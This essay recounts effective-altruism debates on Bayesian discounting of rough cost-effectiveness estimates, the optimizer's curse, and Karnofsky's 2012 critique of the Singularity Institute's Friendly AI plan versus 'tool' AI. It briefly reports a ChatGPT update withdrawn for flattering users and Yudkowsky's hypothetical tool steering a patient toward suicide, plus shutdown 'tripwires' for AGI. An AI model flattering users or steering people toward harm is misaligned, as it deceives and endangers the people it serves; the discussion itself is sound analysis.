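Yudkowsky objected to some of Karnofsky's charts in the Less Wrong discussion of *Why We Can’t Take Expected Value Estimates Literally (Even When They’re Unbiased)*. When s is 1, the adjusted value of 5 is five standard deviations from both the prior's mean and the estimate, so it is very improbable under either. Yudkowsky thought that anyone who got this result should notice their confusion instead of averaging the two. He was right about precise estimates. If a careful trial found that a charity was ten standard deviations better than average, it would be sensible to conclude that the trial was done badly or that charities vary far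 more than the prior allowed.

### Why a larger claim can count for less

Karnofsky was more interested in rough estimates, where the true value could easily be 0 or 2X. He represented this by setting s equal to X, which makes the adjusted value X/(X² + 1). Above 1, larger estimates therefore have smaller adjusted values. An estimate of 1 becomes 0.5, 10 becomes about 0.099, and 100 becomes about 0.01.

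This happens because a vaguer estimate does less to distinguish good actions from bad ones. An estimate of 1, give or take 1, is about seven times as likely if the action is really worth 1 than if it is worth −1. An estimate of 100, give or take 100, is only 2% more likely if the action is worth 1 than if it is worth −1. Someone given the second estimate learns almost nothing about where the action falls in the ordinary range, so their best guess stays close to the average.

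Karnofsky found it intuitive that, if a stranger demanded $10, a threat to harm one person should carry more weight than a threat to harm 100, and a threat to harm an unimaginable number should carry the least.

Karnofsky argued that a discount can look extremely conservative and still be much too small. A donor being cautious in the usual way might grant that an estimate of X is 99.99% likely to be worthless and still count 0.0001 × X. If X is a million, that leaves 100, far more than any ordinary action is worth. Under his adjustment, if the error is as large as the estimate, the value is one millionth.

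### More evidence instead of bigger numbers

That November, Karnofsky worked out the practical consequences in GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*. Suppose K people independently estimate the value of the same charity, and each get X with an error of X. Averaging their results cuts the variance of the error to X²/K, and the adjusted value becomes X/(1 + X²/K).

With one estimate, the adjusted value can never exceed 0.5, however large the claim. If a charity looks ten standard deviations better than average, one rough estimate gives it an adjusted value of 0.099, ten independent estimates raise this to 0.91, and a hundred raise it to 5. If the single estimate were 100 instead of 10, the adjusted value would fall to 0.01. Donors with poor information should therefore improve it before they focus on which option has the highest estimate.

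Independent estimates are hard to get, since people who calculate cost-effectiveness tend to use the same data and make the same simplifications. Karnofsky recommended looking at a charity from many angles and checking its claims against the facts wherever possible, as an investigative journalist would. GiveWell asked that charities meet a minimum estimated cost-effectiveness, and among those that did, it preferred the ones with the strongest evidence.

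### If the error grows more slowly

Karnofsky's result depends on the assumption that the error grows in proportion to the estimate. Suppose instead that s = X^a. The adjusted value is then X/(1 + X^(2a)), which is close to X^(1 − 2a) for large X. It falls as X rises only if a is greater than 1/2. If a is exactly 1/2, the adjusted value keeps rising but never reaches 1, and if a is less than 1/2, it rises without limit.

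| Standard deviation of the error | Estimate of 1 | Estimate of 10 | Estimate of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, whatever the estimate | 0.5 | 5 | 50 |
| 10, whatever the estimate | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| X^(1/4) | 0.5 | 2.4 | 9.1 |
| √X | 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| X/2 | 0.8 | 0.38 | 0.04 |
| X | 0.5 | 0.099 | 0.01 |

If the error is fixed, large estimates remain large after the adjustment. Even when s is 10, the adjustment reduces an estimate of 10,000 only to about 99.

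Toby Ord of Giving What We Can doubted that the error should grow as fast as the estimate, and suggested an error of X/2 or √X for an estimate of X. Halving the error only moves the peak in the adjusted value from an estimate of 1 to an estimate of 2. Using the square root removes the fall after the peak, but still stops any claim from being worth more than one standard deviation above average. Karnofsky replied that in back-of-the-envelope calculations, the chance that the right answer is zero should stay about the same however high the estimate goes, which requires the error to grow in proportion.

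A reader, Ron Noble, found it odd that the better a charity looks, the higher the probability Karnofsky's model assigns to it being one of the worst. This happens because the model uses a symmetrical error. Karnofsky pointed out that a log-normal model, in which the logarithm of a charity's value is normally distributed, avoids this result.

Karnofsky's assumption is reasonable for a product of guesses, because if one of the guesses is ten times too high, so is the product. It is much less reasonable for something people have measured. If a vaccine trial finds that the vaccine prevents ten times as many deaths as expected, the result's margin of error does not grow tenfold too.

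### Thin tails and fat tails

Carl Shulman objected to using a normal distribution as the prior. In a normal distribution, only one case in tens of thousands is more than four standard deviations above the mean, and only one in hundreds of billions is more than seven above. Yet vaccinating people in poor countries seems to save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical spending in rich ones. Smallpox vaccination and the Green Revolution, the spread of high-yield crops that agronomist Norman Borlaug helped start, did far more good still. Someone who began with a normal prior could never believe in these successes, even in hindsight, because a hoax or a systematic error would always seem more likely. Shulman wrote that a model is broken if it gives odds below 10^-100 to something that then happens repeatedly.

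Karnofsky agreed that a normal prior was unreasonable for quantities like lives saved, and said he had used one to keep the illustration simple. He thought a log-normal prior was defensible. If one standard deviation on that scale is a factor of ten, a charity 100 times better than the typical one is two standard deviations above it. About one charity in 44 is at least that good, so the prior allows for interventions like vaccines. But a charity 10^15 times better is 15 standard deviations above the typical one, and the odds against that are more than 10^50 to one.

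Shulman thought this was still far too confident, and argued against it with what he called the Charity Doomsday Argument. Astronomers had tracked 90% of the asteroids large enough to cause an extinction like that of the dinosaurs, for a few million dollars a year over a couple of decades. If humanity has a good chance of a long and populous future, and each future life counts, this work was immensely cost-effective. But on a normal or log-normal prior, almost certainly no charity is immensely cost-effective. The prior therefore implies that humanity will almost certainly die out early or stagnate. Shulman did not think anyone could learn this from hunches about charity. A person who held such a prior and lived to see spacecraft settle the galaxy would have to conclude that they had gone mad or that somebody was faking the evidence.

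A prior with a fatter tail gives different answers. For an estimate of 100 with a standard error of 10, the normal prior gives an adjusted value of 0.99. If the chance of an action being worth X or more instead falls as 1/X², the adjusted value is about 97, because an action worth about 100, though rare, is much more likely than an error of ten standard deviations. For claims with fairly good evidence, the adjusted value can therefore depend heavily on the shape of the prior.

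Karnofsky's hunch was that, for very rough claims, the result depends on whether the prior probability of achieving at least X falls faster than X rises. If a tenfold larger impact is a hundred times less likely, a vague claim of enormous impact should barely change one's estimate, but if it is only five times less likely, the largest claims dominate. Karnofsky said he had not proved this, but it is correct for a simple power-law prior when the errors are as large as the estimates. He suspected that any prior on which the largest claims dominate would have other strange implications, including giving in to Pascal's muggers.

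### Where the prior comes from

BeerAdvocate can calculate the average score of the beers on its site, but nobody knows the average good that a charity does per dollar, and it isn't clear which charities to average over. The prior for a deworming charity could be the average for deworming charities, health charities, all charities, or everything people do to help others. Karnofsky raised this problem himself and said it made any prior hard to justify formally.

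David Barry, a reader of GiveWell's post, showed how much the choice matters. He took a rough figure of $100 to save a life by treating schistosomiasis, a disease caused by parasitic worms, and supposed that it came from the best 5% of charities working on the disease. If the middle 95% of these charities differ in cost-effectiveness by a factor of 10,000, a typical one saves a life for about $4,500. If they differ by a factor of only ten, a typical one saves a life for about $260. Barry took the wider range to be GiveWell's assumption and the narrower one to be Giving What We Can's. On these numbers, two groups that accepted the same raw estimate could disagree about a typical charity by a factor of 17. Barry later realised that the $100 figure also needed a Bayesian adjustment.

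Ord said that Giving What We Can already made such adjustments informally. He compared them to expecting someone who scored 150 on an IQ test to score lower on a second one, because 150 is so far above average. Karnofsky thought the two groups agreed less than this suggested. Giving What We Can's recommendations seemed to him to follow the raw estimates closely, and he didn't know of any analysis it had done of how large the errors in those estimates might be.

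Karnofsky relied on intuition for his own prior. He thought his brain drew on many kinds of past experience, and that a formal prior would leave out most of that experience and could be much less accurate. He admitted that people can use intuition as an excuse to believe what they want to believe.

*The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019), written by a former GiveWell analyst for Coverage Critic, disputes this. Anyone who can draw or describe a prior can do the calculation, however poorly justified the prior is. Since Karnofsky said that such calculations were rarely reasonable, the analyst suspected that he didn't really have a prior in the mathematical sense and was describing ordinary critical thinking. The objection is a good one. Karnofsky's advice may still be sound, but the formula cannot make his scepticism about a particular charity any more certain than the intuition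 he started from. He more or less accepted this, and called the model an illustration of his views, not a proof.

Amodei defended the advice on practical grounds. He did not object to expected value as a goal, but he thought that writing out all the probabilities and payoffs was often like trying to explain the Second World War by simulating every elementary particle on Earth. He noticed that people who achieve a great deal rarely reason this way, and he worried that people seem to forget the caveats once the numbers are written down.

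### The optimizer's curse

A related problem is that the highest estimate on a list tends to be too high, even when every estimate is unbiased. Suppose that 100 charities would each save exactly 10 lives with your donation. You estimate each one separately, and your errors have a standard deviation of 5 lives. The highest of your 100 estimates will be about 22 or 23, but funding that charity will still save only 10 lives.

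Smith and Winkler described this effect formally in 2006 and named it the optimizer's curse. If you choose the option with the highest estimate, you tend to choose one whose error is large and positive. You also tend to choose one whose estimate is less reliable. If your errors have a standard deviation of 1 life for half of the charities and 5 lives for the other half, the charity with the highest estimate will almost always come from the half you know less about.

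Effective altruists had compared many causes, often with very little evidence about any of them, so they had good reason to worry that a cause might rank first partly because of errors in the estimates. Estimates for AI risk were unusually uncertain, so if it came out on top, that was partly to be expected.

Smith and Winkler proposed specifying a prior and the likely error of each estimate, applying Bayes' rule, and ranking the options by the results. Karnofsky's model uses the same procedure, although he did not mention the curse by name. Luke Muehlhauser, who went on to run the Singularity Institute, recommended the same remedy in September 2011 and called it straightforward. Coverage Critic disagreed, arguing that the remedy works for an organisation that has many past estimates and has measured how each project turned out, but that nobody has such records for most philanthropy or could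 have collected them for new causes.

### GiveWell's later practice

GiveWell was still dealing with the curse more than a decade later. Noah Haber, a winner of its contest for criticism of its work, argued that it should calculate a range of possible values for each programme and base its decisions on a figure near the bottom of the range, such as the 20th percentile. GiveWell declined in its December 2023 report *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models*, saying that it already made sceptical adjustments to most of the figures it put into its models, so a further penalty would move its estimates away from what it believed.

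Some of these adjustments are large. Follow-ups to one trial found that people who were treated for worms as children earned 10% more as adults. GiveWell counts only 13% of that effect, because no other study has replicated it and because the treatment had little effect on outcomes such as years of schooling. It counts 74% of the measured effect of vitamin A supplements, and makes almost no adjustment to the results of the trials of preventive malaria drugs. GiveWell makes these adjustments by judgement, without a formal prior, and acknowledges that it doesn't know whether they make its estimates more accurate.

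After making the adjustments, GiveWell ranks programmes mainly by expected value, though it also considers expert opinion and track records. *Raffles, Deworming, and Statistics* compares GiveWell's support for deworming to buying a cheap raffle ticket for a car, which can be a good bet even though the buyer will probably win nothing. GiveWell thinks deworming most likely does very little for people's incomes, but it sometimes funds the treatment because it is cheap and might have a large effect. Donors who dislike such bets can give to a separate fund for programmes that GiveWell is highly confident in.

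GiveWell is willing to fund something that will probably achieve little. Like Karnofsky in 2011, it wants to discount weak evidence before calculating the odds.

### The case of AI risk

Karnofsky's argument works well against people who would fund any charity that offers even a tiny chance of preventing extinction. If their only support is an estimate made by multiplying guesses, and that estimate could easily be wrong by its full amount, the size of the future does not strengthen their case. Yudkowsky also rejected such arguments, but he did not think his own case depended on them. He thought any plan for the world's philanthropy that spent less than ten million dollars a year on making AI safe was "just stupid".

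The argument is weaker when part of the calculation is well known. Karnofsky put his prior on the total good that an action does. This makes sense for a mugger, since a bigger promise is a reason to doubt the mugger's story. But suppose a rough estimate puts the value of a project against extinction at 10, give or take 10, and a census then finds twice as many people as expected. The estimate becomes 20, give or take 20, and its adjusted value falls from 0.099 to 0.05, so the project looks worse because there are more people to save. A donor who instead puts the prior on the project's chance of success avoids this absurd result and concludes that the project's value has doubled. That donor still needs evidence about that chance, and in 2011 there was very little for any work on AI risk.

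Nick Beckstead accepted most of Karnofsky's general points, including that a crazily high estimate can be evidence against a charity. But he was very sceptical that they could show work on existential risk to be less cost-effective than health programmes in poor countries. As in 2010, he found it plausible that donors could reduce that risk very slightly. Karnofsky replied that, in his experience, people could have made rough calculations predicting enormous value for a great many actions, few of which had worked out. His prior was therefore narrow enough to heavily discount a claim like a "1% chance of saving the world", though neither he nor Beckstead had counted how often such claims succeed.

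This argument does not imply that AI risk is a poor cause once people have investigated it. Karnofsky later agreed that Bayesian adjustment does not rule out existential risk charities in general. He had already written in GiveWell's follow-up that a very high rough estimate can make further investigation more worthwhile. In his model, a charity's adjusted value rises as independent evidence in its favour accumulates.

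Amodei doubted in 2011 that such an investigation would help much yet. He commented on GiveWell's original post that most of the extreme technologies and threats people had proposed were poorly understood and relatively far off, and that some might not be real. The existential risks he took seriously then were mainly asteroids and nuclear war. He did not expect ever to face a practical choice between giving to a charity that reduced existential risk and one that relieved poverty.

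## Karnofsky's 2012 case against funding the Singularity Institute

When GiveWell's readers asked about the Singularity Institute, Karnofsky could for years answer that GiveWell covered only a few areas, such as international aid. That answer no longer applied once GiveWell Labs, its new project, began to consider giving opportunities of any kind. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, published in May 2012, Karnofsky (2012) explained why GiveWell still did not plan to recommend the Institute.

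Karnofsky showed a draft of the essay to Luke Muehlhauser, the Institute's executive director, before posting it only on Less Wrong, where he expected everyone interested to see it. According to Alignment Forum's *Holden Karnofsky*, it became the most-upvoted article ever on Less Wrong, a site full of the Institute's supporters.

Karnofsky had long assumed that his doubts came from not understanding AI well enough. After many conversations with the Institute's supporters and other people who knew the subject, he decided that his doubts were sound and that nobody had clearly answered them. He did not claim to have a tight case against the Institute, because he found its arguments too vague to allow one.

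### An AI with supposedly safe goals

The Institute wanted the first AGI to be "Friendly", meaning that its goals would fit reasonably well with what humans want. Researchers would work out a theory of such goals, then either build the AGI themselves or give the theory to whoever did. Karnofsky imagined a best case in which the Institute had a formal argument that its AGI was safe, 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the argument, and the Institute then switched the AGI on and let it reshape the world. Even then, he estimated a more than 90% chance of a disaster about as bad as if nobody had tried to make the AGI Friendly.

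Karnofsky quoted Wei Dai, a Less Wrong member, on cryptography. Even after decades of practice, cryptographers still prove that a system is secure, and then someone finds a mistake in the proof or an attack that the proof's definition of security left out. Karnofsky thought the risks with AI were worse. Programmers might fail to translate their values into a formal goal, or translate them perfectly and discover that the values themselves lead to catastrophe. The goal might also be fine while the AI's model of the world contains a flaw that appears only after the AI has greatly changed its surroundings. He argued that complex plans usually fail without feedback, and that this plan allowed no trial run.

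Anyone who accepts this objection also accepts that AGI is dangerous. Karnofsky had written on GiveWell's blog in 2010 that the risks deserved serious discussion, and his 90% figure implies that AGI would be more dangerous, even after careful work, than the Institute hoped. The objection therefore counts against the Institute and its plan much more than against AI risk as a cause. A donor who agreed with it could sensibly have funded research into safer designs or efforts to stop people from building AGI at all.

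Yudkowsky (2012) replied in June with *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, asking how Karnofsky could know in advance that all those experts would miss something. Human values are complicated, but he thought the number of traps must be finite because the brain has hundreds or thousands of distinct areas, not trillions. He considered disaster certain without a proof that an AI would keep its goals while it rewrote itself, but said that even with this proof the AI only might work. Most of the safety would have to come from choosing the right goals. He said he would be fairly relaxed about the outcome if humanity had two hundred years and no penalty for wrong guesses.

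Karnofsky admitted that his figure was an intuition. But with his condition about wrong guesses, Yudkowsky conceded much of the objection that the plan allowed only one guess. A reader also doubted that a finite number of traps was very reassuring. Hackers had recently broken into Google's Chrome browser by chaining together 14 different bugs, and Chrome is a simpler case because it doesn't rewrite itself.

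In July, Muehlhauser's *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute* (2012) agreed that Friendly AI was very hard and added other difficulties. For example, an AI's values might change for the worse when it revised its basic picture of what the world contains. Muehlhauser thought the objection mattered only if someone had a safer alternative, and he took Karnofsky's alternative to be "tool" AI. Karnofsky answered in the comments that even if tools were no safer, the Institute's approach could be dangerous compared with methods that nobody had thought of yet.

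### Tools and agents

Karnofsky used Google Maps to illustrate what he meant by a tool. When you ask for directions, the program scores several routes on factors like distance and likely traffic, then shows you the best one. If you don't like the route, you can change the settings or ignore the advice. The program plans routes much better than a person can, but it has no goal that it could advance by tricking you.

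An agent would do the same calculation and then carry out the best action itself, like a car that chose a route and set off. Programmers can usually keep the calculation and leave out the action. IBM's Watson, for example, answered questions aloud on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could have displayed its top answers and their scores instead. Since practically all software could run as a tool, Karnofsky expected that AGI could too. People could then use a tool AGI to examine designs for a safe agent and test the agent's goals by experiment, which might make all earlier theory about Friendly AI obsolete.

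The Institute had discussed "oracles", AIs that only answer questions, but Karnofsky thought it always pictured an oracle as an agent that people had trapped in a box or made helpful. He found almost nothing from the Institute on why AGI would have to be an agent, which was one of the things that bothered him most.

Some supporters had told Karnofsky that AGI would come from software that rewrites itself, and that this process would inevitably produce an agent. He saw no reason why a tool couldn't go through a set number of rounds of improvement and come out as a better tool. Others said that a tool would have to act to collect data. He answered that it could work with the data it had and identify further data for people to collect. Still others expected people to build agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals did. Karnofsky replied that anyone that reckless would be unlikely to slow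 down to use the Institute's theory, so the world would need security measures against them instead.

Yudkowsky thought tool AI sounded safe mainly because Karnofsky had described it in English. In a 2011 exchange with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who supported the Institute, Karnofsky had sketched a tool AGI as a short program that goes through every possible action, predicts and scores each outcome, and reports the best action. But no program can check every possible action, and even Google Maps doesn't check every route. Mathematicians took 15 years to prove that some positions of a Rubik's Cube need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to find a program that could solve any position in 20. An AI that beat humans at such problems would have to invent its own methods, and its suggestions would depend on those methods as well as on what its users had asked for.

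Users would then have to understand the suggestions. If you ask Deep Blue why you should move a pawn, the true answer is a search through billions of move sequences. If a tool recommends a DNA sequence because the resulting protein will cure cancer, nobody can confirm that by reading the sequence. You could tell the tool to choose plans that people understand, but then it has to predict how people will react to what it tells them. Yudkowsky adapted an example from a reader in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The tool answers that the patient will certainly die soon, the patient commits suicide, and the disease is gone at no cost.

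He concluded that a safe tool would need largely the same experts as a safe agent, just as someone who improves sales for an orange company could do the same for a banana company. He also denied that most software works like Google Maps. Computers reallocate memory, cars adjust their fuel mix, and trading programs buy shares without asking anyone. He accepted that tools might be the best approach, but he thought it unfair to call the Institute negligent for not discussing them, because AI pioneers such as John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky had not seen them as the obvious solution.

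In the comments on Yudkowsky's reply, Karnofsky made a more precise proposal based on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal agent that maximizes its reward. If someone developed a practical approximation of AIXI, they could write a program that computed the best policy, printed it in readable form and answered questions about its effects, all by fixed procedures with no goals of their own. The program could not carry out the policy itself. People would examine the policy, adjust the program until the policy looked safe, and then carry it out by other means. They would automate more of the work only after the program had repeatedly given good results.

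Yudkowsky replied that AIXI's goals could refer only to its own sensory input, not to the outside world. It makes its predictions by combining a huge number of programs, and nobody would know what any of them represented. Asking the AI about a policy's effects wouldn't solve the problem, because every policy has countless effects and the AI would have to know which ones people care about. An AI that did not know people value music might suggest a way to free up computer storage without mentioning that it would overwrite everyone's music collections.

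Karnofsky said that he had used AIXI only to make the discussion precise, and that ordinary software developers had repeatedly overcome such problems. He could make no sense of the raw calculations inside Google Maps, but the map on the screen let him follow its advice. Yudkowsky answered that the winning entry for the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict which films people would like, blended 107 algorithms, and that it would be much harder to work out why it made any particular recommendation. He complained that people who argue by comparison each stick to a favourite one, which he called "reference class tennis". Karnofsky guessed that the contest's winners did have good ways to see why their program made its recommendations, and asked for examples of software that developers had needed to prove safe before running it.

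A reader suggested cryptographic software and the space shuttle's navigation code. Another pointed out that even cryptography with a correct proof can fail in practice, because an attacker can work out the secret key by timing the computer. Karnofsky had already quoted a similar worry from Wei Dai.

Karnofsky was right that the Institute had assumed AGI would be an agent without properly arguing for it. Famous researchers had also overlooked tools, but that doesn't justify the assumption. Yudkowsky did find a real weakness in the tool proposal, however. If people follow a plan they can't evaluate, they are carrying out the AI's action for it, and a tool is then little safer than an agent.

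### Whether early research would stay relevant

Karnofsky also thought the Institute's work would matter only if AI developed in a very particular way, with a sudden jump from specialised programs to AGI. If progress was gradual, specialised AIs might change the world so much, or help researchers so much, that any theory from 2012 would be useless. In the exchange GiveWell (2011) published, Tallinn had hoped for research on "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut down an AGI if it behaved unexpectedly, though he granted that nobody could yet say exactly how valuable they were. Karnofsky replied that this was exactly his issue, and compared some of the Institute's work to designing Facebook before the Internet was in use.

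Karnofsky also argued that programmers might never need a separate theory of Friendliness. They judged the intelligence of Apple's assistant Siri by how helpful it was, and if AGI developed in the same way, they might make it friendly while making it intelligent. He thought it more than 90% likely that the Institute's distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would end up seeming nonsensical, irrelevant or unimportant. He expected the Institute's work to have no effect on the risk of extinction, but if it did have one, he expected it to increase the risk.

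This part of the essay weakens the case for AI risk as a cause, since an AGI that is friendly by default needs little safety research. But Karnofsky did not dismiss the danger. He mentioned more familiar doubts, such as whether AGI would come soon and whether it would bother to attack humans. He also observed that humans would like to be rid of mosquitoes but have not managed it, despite being far more intelligent. If those had been his only objections, he would have found the Institute's scenario likely enough to be worth investing in.

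Muehlhauser answered that the case did not depend on a sudden jump. Even with gradual progress, he argued, machines would eventually do most tasks because people can easily copy and modify them. He also thought safety research might take long enough that people should start early. The Institute wanted a team of specialists to work out, among other things, which research would still be useful later. One reader found this unsettling because it sounded like a way to avoid being specific.

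Karnofsky thought a broader mission made the Institute harder to assess. Donors could compare it with other groups and check its results if it was developing one particular theory, but if it would do anything that might reduce AI risk, they had much less to check and needed much more confidence in its staff.

### The Institute's record

Karnofsky was not confident in the Institute's staff. GiveWell could usually ask whether a charity was repeating something that had worked before, but here he had to judge the staff's general competence. Although one of the Institute's main aims was to make people aware of AI risk, he had read most of its publications without finding a clear answer to his objections.

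The Institute's supporters cited Peter Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil as impressive backers. After watching both men speak, Karnofsky suspected that they disagreed with the Institute. Thiel seemed to want faster innovation in general, and Kurzweil seemed to expect safety to come from transparency and strong institutions. As in 2011, Karnofsky also wanted achievements that outsiders could judge, and he suggested a commercially successful invention.

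Karnofsky was especially bothered that the Institute's staff and supporters seemed to believe they were unusually rational. He had enjoyed the Sequences, Yudkowsky's series of essays on how to think, but he compared them to good essays about basketball, which don't show that the writer can play. He worried that this belief led the Institute to blame its critics' reasoning instead of improving its own arguments. He also thought the staff spent too much time on Less Wrong posts and rationality training, and too little on AI.

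Karnofsky also wrote that someone stole $118,803 from the Institute in 2009, about 22% of its $541,080 budget for that year. He considered the theft a major failure of hiring or financial controls.

Muehlhauser had already conceded much of this. After reading the draft, he told Karnofsky that the complaints were either correct, especially about past competence, or wrong but not yet answered in clear writing. In a comment under the essay, he was harsher than Karnofsky. As an intern in April 2011, he had felt uncomfortable suggesting that people donate. When he took over that November and phoned the Institute's advisers, most of them said nobody there had ever asked for their advice. He said that the basic practices the Institute had lacked were all in *Nonprofits for Dummies*, and that lack of money was not why it had failed to adopt many of them. Yudkowsky replied that he had known he couldn't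 run an organisation, and that donations had kept the Institute going until it found someone who could. According to a reader, Yudkowsky had read a *Dummies* guide to nonprofits in 2000, when he was founding the Institute.

Muehlhauser listed improvements since September 2011, including these:

| Before September 2011 | By May 2012 |
|---|---|
| No strategic plan | A plan approved by the board |
| No donor database, or a broken one | A comprehensive database |
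| Staff ignored the accountant's recommendations | Staff were working with the accountant and looking for a bookkeeper |
| Little monitoring of funds | Three or four people regularly checked the accounts |
| Very few peer-reviewed papers | More due in 2012 than in all earlier years combined |

Most of these changes came before Karnofsky's essay, so he can't take credit for them. Muehlhauser himself said they showed that the organisation was only then reaching basic competence.

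He dated the theft to 2010, and said that the Institute had won court judgments for much of the money and was pursuing the rest. In the comments on his July reply, someone involved in the decision said that the board had expected to suffer for reporting the theft but had reported it anyway, partly because it owed donors honesty and partly because embezzlers typically rob several charities before one charity goes public. The Institute still had no outside audit, and was interviewing bookkeepers to get its records ready for one.

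Muehlhauser granted that people at the Institute, including himself, had often overestimated their own rationality. He said the Institute hadn't tried very hard to get impressive endorsements. Prominent scientists began to speak up about AI risk later, in 2014. He also said the Institute had done little research because a serious team would need very able mathematicians and at least a few million dollars a year, and it had been trying to attract both.

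Over the following year, the Institute left rationality training to a separate group, the Center for Applied Rationality. It also sold its annual conference and put most of its effort into mathematical research. These changes addressed Karnofsky's complaint that the staff were busy with other things, but not his doubts about the research.

### Where donors should put their money

Karnofsky still considered global catastrophic risks a promising cause for GiveWell Labs to investigate. But he told donors not to fund a group merely because it was the only one they knew of working on their cause. They could instead pay into a donor-advised fund, an account from which donors can later recommend grants to charities, and put "existential risk" in its name. He thought this would do more for the Institute's mission than a donation would, because it would give the Institute a reason to improve.

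Muehlhauser thought reforming the Institute would be easier than replacing it, and that withholding money would slow its progress. He also warned that the companies that run donor-advised funds don't have to follow a donor's wishes, but after looking into it he agreed that they were unlikely to refuse. Wei Dai asked Karnofsky what a group that met his standard would have achieved, and how likely one was to appear in the next five or ten years if donors held back. This was a good challenge because a new group can hardly build a record without money. Karnofsky had partly allowed for it by saying that the case for giving the Institute some funding was stronger than the case for giving it as much as it had.

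Muehlhauser compared the Institute with other groups that worked on existential risk, while Karnofsky compared it with every charity that asks for donations. Karnofsky did not accept that the size of the stakes put existential risk ahead of everything else, partly because he thought rough estimates should not be taken literally. Karnofsky (2016), who by then had changed his mind about AI risk, recalled thinking for some time that his main disagreement with most of the Institute's supporters was over Pascal's mugging.

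### The objections in hindsight

ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in 2022, was much closer to Karnofsky's tool than to the Institute's agent. It answered questions on almost any subject and left people to decide what to do. But companies soon turned the same kind of model into agents by letting it write commands, having an ordinary program carry them out, and feeding back the results. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI released Claude Code and Codex, which edit files and run programs for their users. Karnofsky was right that developers can separate calculation from action, but the separation also makes action easy to add, and customers will pay for it because it saves them work. Tools are also not always as candid as he expected. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that had made it flatter users, and said that training on users' ratings had probably contributed.

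Nobody has tested Karnofsky's prediction that a carefully designed Friendly AI would end in disaster, because no leading company tries to build an AI with provably safe goals. Companies train models on huge amounts of text, correct them with human feedback, and test, release and revise them. This is much closer to the experimental approach he wanted, although it is safe only as long as people can recover from the failures. The Institute's leaders have since become at least as pessimistic as he was. In 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who had succeeded Muehlhauser, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for halting the development of more powerful AI.

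Karnofsky was mostly right that the Institute's theory would prove irrelevant, since the companies that build today's language models make little use of its early mathematics. He was also partly right that intelligence and friendliness would develop together, because chatbots became much more useful when developers trained them to follow instructions. But the question of how to give an AI the goals its makers intend remains relevant, and the largest AI companies now employ teams of researchers to work on it. The case for supporting the Institute in 2012 was therefore stronger for donors who wanted somebody to start on that problem than for donors who valued its theorems.

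## The preference for proven causes among poverty-focused members

Karnofsky's 2012 essay allowed that another group might do useful work on AI risk. But many members who gave to the global poor thought nobody could tell whether any such work did good, and they preferred causes where someone had checked the results.

Peter Hurford, a member who now uses the name Peter Wildeford, defended this preference in August 2013 in *Why I'm skeptical about unproven causes (and you should be too)* (Wildeford, 2013). He agreed that the far future matters more than anything else and that people can influence it, but he did not think they could do so reliably. He called work on existential risk and animal suffering speculative because its supporters could only guess at its effects, and said he would go back to giving to GiveWell's top charities.

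### The record of common sense

Wildeford gave three arguments that sound reasonable but that he thought rested on common sense, which has a poor record of picking good causes. The first was that cultural exchanges between the United States and China make nuclear war less likely by creating goodwill. The second was that funding the Singularity Institute, which had just become the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes a benevolent superintelligence more likely because the institute writes papers on AI. The third was that economic growth helps people handle later problems by leaving them richer and better educated.

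Part of his evidence was a quiz by Ben Todd of 80,000 Hours, in which readers see descriptions of eight social programmes and guess which ones worked. Few people do well. One programme, Even Start, taught reading to parents and children together but had no effect on literacy. A commenter asked whether Todd had picked the eight at random or for their surprising results. If he picked them because their results were surprising, the quiz shows that sensible programmes can fail, but not how often.

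The rest came from GiveWell, which had looked into three impressive claims and been disappointed each time:

- People often said that the Fred Hollows Foundation could cure blindness for $50. GiveWell found the figure suspect.
- GiveWell once ranked VillageReach first and estimated that it saved a life for under $1,000. It kept revising the estimate until it wasn't sure that the charity had any effect.
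- The published cost of deworming, which MacAskill had relied on in 2010, was $3.41 per year of healthy life. GiveWell found five errors in the spreadsheets, and the corrected figure was $326.43.

If estimates for well-studied health programmes can be wrong by a factor of 100, estimates for AI safety work could easily be worse. But GiveWell went on supporting some deworming after it found the errors in the deworming estimate. A cause whose first estimate was bad needs checking, but may still turn out to be good.

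Some supporters of speculative causes replied that these causes would still come out ahead even if their estimates were 1,000 times too high. Wildeford answered with an example from Nate Silver's book *The Signal and the Noise*. The ratings agency Moody's, which had far more data than anyone had about AI, raised its estimated default risk for top-rated securities by 50% to be safe, but defaults turned out about 200 times more common than the agencies had claimed. Silver calculated that the risk of a mortgage-backed security could change by a factor of 160,000, depending on whether homeowners default independently or all together.

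He also cited the psychologist James Shanteau, who found that experts judge well when they deal with stable things and get feedback, and badly when they predict changing human behaviour without feedback. Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute agreed that experts' predictions of when AI would arrive were nearly worthless, but thought arguments about how a powerful AI would behave were much more solid. He pointed out that nobody had predicted when the iPhone would appear, but economists could have predicted that competitors would copy it.

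Wildeford concluded that speculative causes probably looked too good to be true. Thorstad later discussed a similar standard, that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, in the podcast episode *David Thorstad evidence uncertainty and existential risk*.

### Biases and the lottery with no stated odds

Wildeford thought several known biases made speculative projects look better than they were. People overestimate how well their plans will go and how much control they have. They hear about the attempts to change history that worked, but not the ones that failed. They also overestimate the odds of plans with many steps. A plan that needs ten independent steps to succeed, each with a 90% chance, has only a 35% chance overall.

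His claim that existential risk was "cool and high status" while poverty was not drew some mockery. One commenter asked him to pass the news on to the Gates Foundation and the United Nations. He then limited the claim to effective altruists and Less Wrong readers, which made it more plausible.

He admitted that other biases work against speculative causes, including a tendency to dismiss whatever sounds absurd and a dislike of unknown odds. He expected the biases in favour of these causes to be stronger, because nobody working on them gets the feedback that would correct a mistake. He had no measurements to support this guess.

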